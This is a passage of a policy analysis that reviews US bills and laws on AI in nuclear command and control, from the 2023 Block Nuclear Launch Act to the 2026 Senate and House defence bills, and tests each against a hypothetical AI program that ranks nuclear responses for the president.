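AI that works well could also speed escalation. If one country used it to track another's missile launchers and submarines continuously, the second might fear losing its ability to retaliate. Kimball argues that this fear could lead the second country to build more weapons or strike first in a crisis. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* raises a related worry about "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or military strikes to stop a missile before launch. Leaders might be tempted to attack because software predicted a launch.

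These arguments rest on strategic reasoning rather than experiments. They are still important because a human in the loop offers little protection against the risks they describe. Everyone involved could understand the AI's output, check it properly and decide to escalate anyway.

### How close the Pentagon is

Kimball speaks of a "rush" to bring AI into nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered both opportunities and risks, see less urgency at the Pentagon. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, though progress continued in some nuclear areas, such as cybersecurity for NC3. It also called the 2024 US-China statement on human control a welcome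 first step, with much work left to do.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that militaries are spending billions on AI, but not on putting it into nuclear decisions. Correll's description of AI as "integral" to STRATCOM's mission is slightly at odds with that claim, although much of STRATCOM's mission is not nuclear.

Slow progress on nuclear AI is reassuring only if nuclear and conventional command systems stay separate, and Kimball points out that the Pentagon plans to integrate them. An AI tool that the military had adopted for conventional intelligence or targeting could then shape what officers told the president in a nuclear crisis, even if nobody had approved it for that purpose.

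## What the bills and laws would forbid

Congress appears to have enacted only one provision specifically about AI and nuclear weapons, in December 2024, and it carries no penalty. Members have proposed tougher ones before and since. Most would ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, which the military already rules out, and very few would restrict the AI advice that worries critics.

### The 2023 bill and amendment

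Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in 2023 with Senators Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, backed it in the House. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists 20 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors in the House.

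The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would prohibit spending federal money to use an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or "to select or engage targets" for a launch. The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use.

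The bill probably would not have covered decision support, even though selecting targets sounds like advisory work. It used Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapons system, and software that drew up a target list for the president would not meet that definition because it would not engage any targets. A weapon that did meet the definition would nearly always fail the bill's requirement that a person control selection and engagement, so in practice the bill was close to a flat ban on autonomous nuclear launch.

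The bill used the directive's definition as it stood on the date of enactment, so the Pentagon could not have loosened the ban later by rewriting the directive.

The sponsors drew on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. The commission wanted the United States to state publicly its existing policy that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", and to ask Russia and China to make the same commitment. The bill would have made that policy law without broadening it much. Its findings also quote the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions that inform the president's decision, but the ban itself does not cover those actions.

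The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Lieu also proposed an amendment to the fiscal 2024 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. According to Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'*, the amendment would have required the Pentagon to set up a system ensuring meaningful human control over any nuclear launch. People would have had the final say on targets and on when, where and how to hit them, though a president could have exercised it by accepting a machine's first suggestion.

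The amendment seems not to have become law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an AI advocacy group, said in the group's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems" until the following year's act.

### Section 1638

Section 1638 of that act, the fiscal 2025 NDAA, opens with a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion. Congress sees opportunities for AI to strengthen the security of communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of nuclear weapons. It also wants "particular care" taken that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, carries the text as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

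Under the statement of policy that follows, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the proper working of weapons systems, checks that an order is genuine, and a requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

In the statute, a positive human action is a deliberate act by a person in the "execution", or carrying out, of the president's order, such as an officer confirming that the order is genuine. This wording does not cover the warning and advice that come before the order. The statute therefore covers less than the 2022 posture review, though it is harder to withdraw.

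Section 1638 is almost certainly unenforceable in court. It sets no penalty, cuts off no funding, requires no report and does not define "positive human actions". Its main value is political. A senator could quote it to STRATCOM's commander and ask how a particular AI tool complied, although the commander could answer in general terms. Some supporters have overstated it. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* says it directs that nuclear weapons stay under "meaningful human control", a phrase that is not in the section.

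Encode worked on the provision with staff of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, and led a coalition that included former defence officials, AI safety researchers and arms-control experts. Encode credits Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs with championing the provision in Congress. Markey and Lieu had asked for a spending ban in 2023 but got a statement of policy instead.

The final text of section 1638 came out in December 2024, a few weeks after President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* treats the statute and the agreement as the same policy. They are close, but section 1638 protects human control over the steps that carry out the decision, not the decision itself.

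### The fiscal 2026 act

President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 on 18 December 2025 (Holland & Knight, 2025). It contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. None of the major ones that Basumallik and colleagues describe is about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but the law is more than 3,000 pages long and could contain a minor one that is.

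Two of its general provisions could still affect STRATCOM. A steering committee of senior Pentagon officials must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on advanced AI, including guardrails to maintain "appropriate human decision-making". The Pentagon must also assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a program used by a small team of nuclear planners might never qualify, even if it were important.

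### Why so many bills appeared in 2026

Congress became much more active in 2026, mainly because of disputes about conventional weapons and surveillance. On 9 January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In June, President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

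Under the "any lawful use" policy, a vendor cannot refuse a use that the law allows, so statutes are the main outside limit on what the Pentagon does with the vendor's model. No statute currently bars a language model from drafting nuclear options.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March (Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, 2026). It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for "the launch or detonation of nuclear weapons", in the words of her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). It would also prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, and from using it to spy on Americans.

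Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further on 2 June with the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which would bar AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well as launching them (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also treat nuclear command and control as a "high-consequence" use of AI. Senior Pentagon leaders would have to approve such a use and notify Congress before it began, according to *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*. Another clause would require additional human review of uncertain or anomalous AI outputs. Of all the proposals, hers comes closest to regulating nuclear decision support.

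Two other Democratic proposals focus on how people use weapons. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would require a clear chain of command for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and make operators check AI outputs against US and international law. The Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act, from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, would require training and design features that help commanders understand a weapon and the setting where they use it. According to Just Security, Kelly's bill comes closest of the Senate proposals to a working definition of meaningful human control, although none gives a complete one.

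### The Senate and House defence bills

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both senior Democrats on defence, introduced the text that has advanced furthest. The Senate Armed Services Committee's Republican majority agreed to include most of it in the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which the committee approved 18 to 9 on 10 June. Some news outlets have mislabelled this as the fiscal 2026 bill, which had become law almost six months earlier.

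The Senate bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it leaves out Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. For autonomous weapons and military AI more generally, the bill would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The bill also borrows heavily from Kelly and Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's part in adding that language. Liang notes that the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

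The House bill is more limited. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Neither Liang nor Basumallik and colleagues mention any ban in the bill on AI launching nuclear weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, complained that the House had failed to strengthen requirements for human oversight of autonomous weapons.

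Both bills then met opposition unrelated to AI. The House rejected the terms of debate for its bill by 224 votes to 198 on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version on 14 July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter identification measure that lacked the votes to pass the Senate.

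No final version of the NDAA appears to have become law by early December 2026. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include AI rules. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, which summarizes the separate bill that funds the Pentagon, also cites the NDAA as a Senate bill, S. 4784. This is late but not very unusual. Since fiscal 1977, the NDAA has become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, or around mid-November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then will lapse.

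### A test case

Suppose an AI program rates a nuclear attack on the United States as likely and ranks the possible responses. The president reads the list and approves the top-ranked response. Officers then authenticate the order and crews carry it out.

| Text | Status | Main restriction | Would it forbid this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch Act, 2023 | Lapsed | No money for autonomous nuclear launch or targeting without human control | No. The program advises and is not a weapon |
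| Lieu amendment, fiscal 2024 | Apparently not enacted | Human control over any launch | Probably not. The president has the final say |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Law | AI should not compromise positive human action | No. People carry out the order |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Law | Assessment of major AI systems | No |
| Slotkin | Introduced in March 2026 | No AI for launch or detonation | Probably not |
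| Gillibrand | Introduced in June 2026 | No AI for launch or nuclear targeting; approval and notice for use in NC3 | Possibly, if ranking counts as targeting |
| Schiff | Introduced in 2026 | Accountability and legal checks for weapons | No |
| Kelly–Subramanyam | Partly in the Senate bill | Training and design for human responsibility | No |
| Senate NDAA (Coons–Reed), fiscal 2027 | Pending | No AI for a "decision to initiate" a launch | Probably not |
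| House NDAA, fiscal 2027 | Passed the House | Pentagon must update its policy | No |

Only Gillibrand's bill has a good chance of forbidding any of this, and whether it would depends on what the program ranks. If the program matched warheads to targets, the targeting ban would probably apply. If it ranked war plans whose targets human planners had chosen years earlier, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it did no targeting. On that reading, the program would be legal with senior approval and a notice to Congress.

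A court or a cautious lawyer might read the Senate bill's ban as covering advice, since in ordinary English someone who consults a program before deciding has used it for the decision. The narrower reading, which would allow advice, is more likely because the committee left out the targeting ban that Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier and wants the Pentagon to use more AI.

None of the texts would clearly stop the program from telling the president that an attack was likely.

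### Objections to a ban

A ban would repeat current military policy, which is a common objection to it. In 2023, AI advisers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Fox News that AI would assess data and offer options while people had the final say. But the executive branch can change its policies without a vote, and it is rewriting one of the main ones now. A statute would barely constrain the military if it never intended to let AI launch anything, and would still bind a later administration that did intend to.

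Others may object that Congress would be intruding on the president's powers as commander in chief. This objection is weak against a launch ban, which leaves the decision to the president and stops a machine from making it. Congress also controls military spending and has constitutional power to regulate the armed forces. The objection would be much stronger against a ban on AI advice, which would limit what the president could consult in an emergency.

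Another argument for letting a machine retaliate automatically is that it would deter an enemy who hoped to escape retaliation by killing the president and cutting communications in a first strike. But the machine could also retaliate after a false alarm, with nobody able to stop it. Submarines that can survive a first strike already provide much of the same deterrence, and STRATCOM has not asked for an automatic system.

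The most serious objection comes from people who want more regulation, who argue that a launch ban would not cover AI's advisory role. The test case supports them. A Just Security article discusses how much time, information and independence a person needs for oversight to work. It calls it "questionable" whether operators have meaningful control if they approve only a program's final output without examining the data and assumptions behind it. Its examples come from conventional targeting, but a president with eight minutes would have even less chance to examine them.

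A ban on advice from software would be hard to write because software already merges the warning data. A broad ban might outlaw systems the military has used for years, or a filter that removes false alarms. A narrower law could forbid software from ranking nuclear responses or hiding any option the staff had prepared. It could also require that officers see the infrared and radar readings separately. None of the 2026 proposals appears to be that detailed about nuclear advice.

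### Testing rules and fail-safe reviews

Testing rules would allow AI advice but require the Pentagon to show that it was good enough. Slotkin's bill would require evidence that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained human operators. If that rule were applied to missile warning, Congress would get error rates that STRATCOM has not given it publicly. The comparison could still miss automation bias, because a program might outperform officers in a test but make them less careful when they use it. Schiff's bill would also require tests of how people and machines work together, which is closer to what happens in a crisis.

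Both sets of tests apply to weapons or the use of force, so they might not cover software that only advises STRATCOM. The Senate bill may reach further, since the Senate Armed Services Committee describes its review process as covering "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities". The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that these systems work in realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang, and good tests of nuclear warning software would be expensive.

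Detailed rules can also go out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could make prescriptive rules expire after one or two years, so that it has to revisit them. This is sensible for technical standards but less so for a ban on letting AI decide to launch, because the reasons for keeping a person in charge of that decision do not depend on which model the Pentagon uses.

A fail-safe review would examine the whole system of weapons, warning and command for ways it could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. A test of one program might show that it classified infrared data well, but a review could find that the same program also processed the radar data, so the two sources did not confirm a warning independently. Reviewers could also follow an AI assessment from the warning centre to the president's conference call and check whether its uncertainty was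 still reported there.

A review would not forbid anything by itself, and much of it would have to stay classified. It would work best alongside a launch ban and testing rules. The Senate bill's proposed repository of AI failures and near misses could give reviewers real cases to study if it covered nuclear systems.
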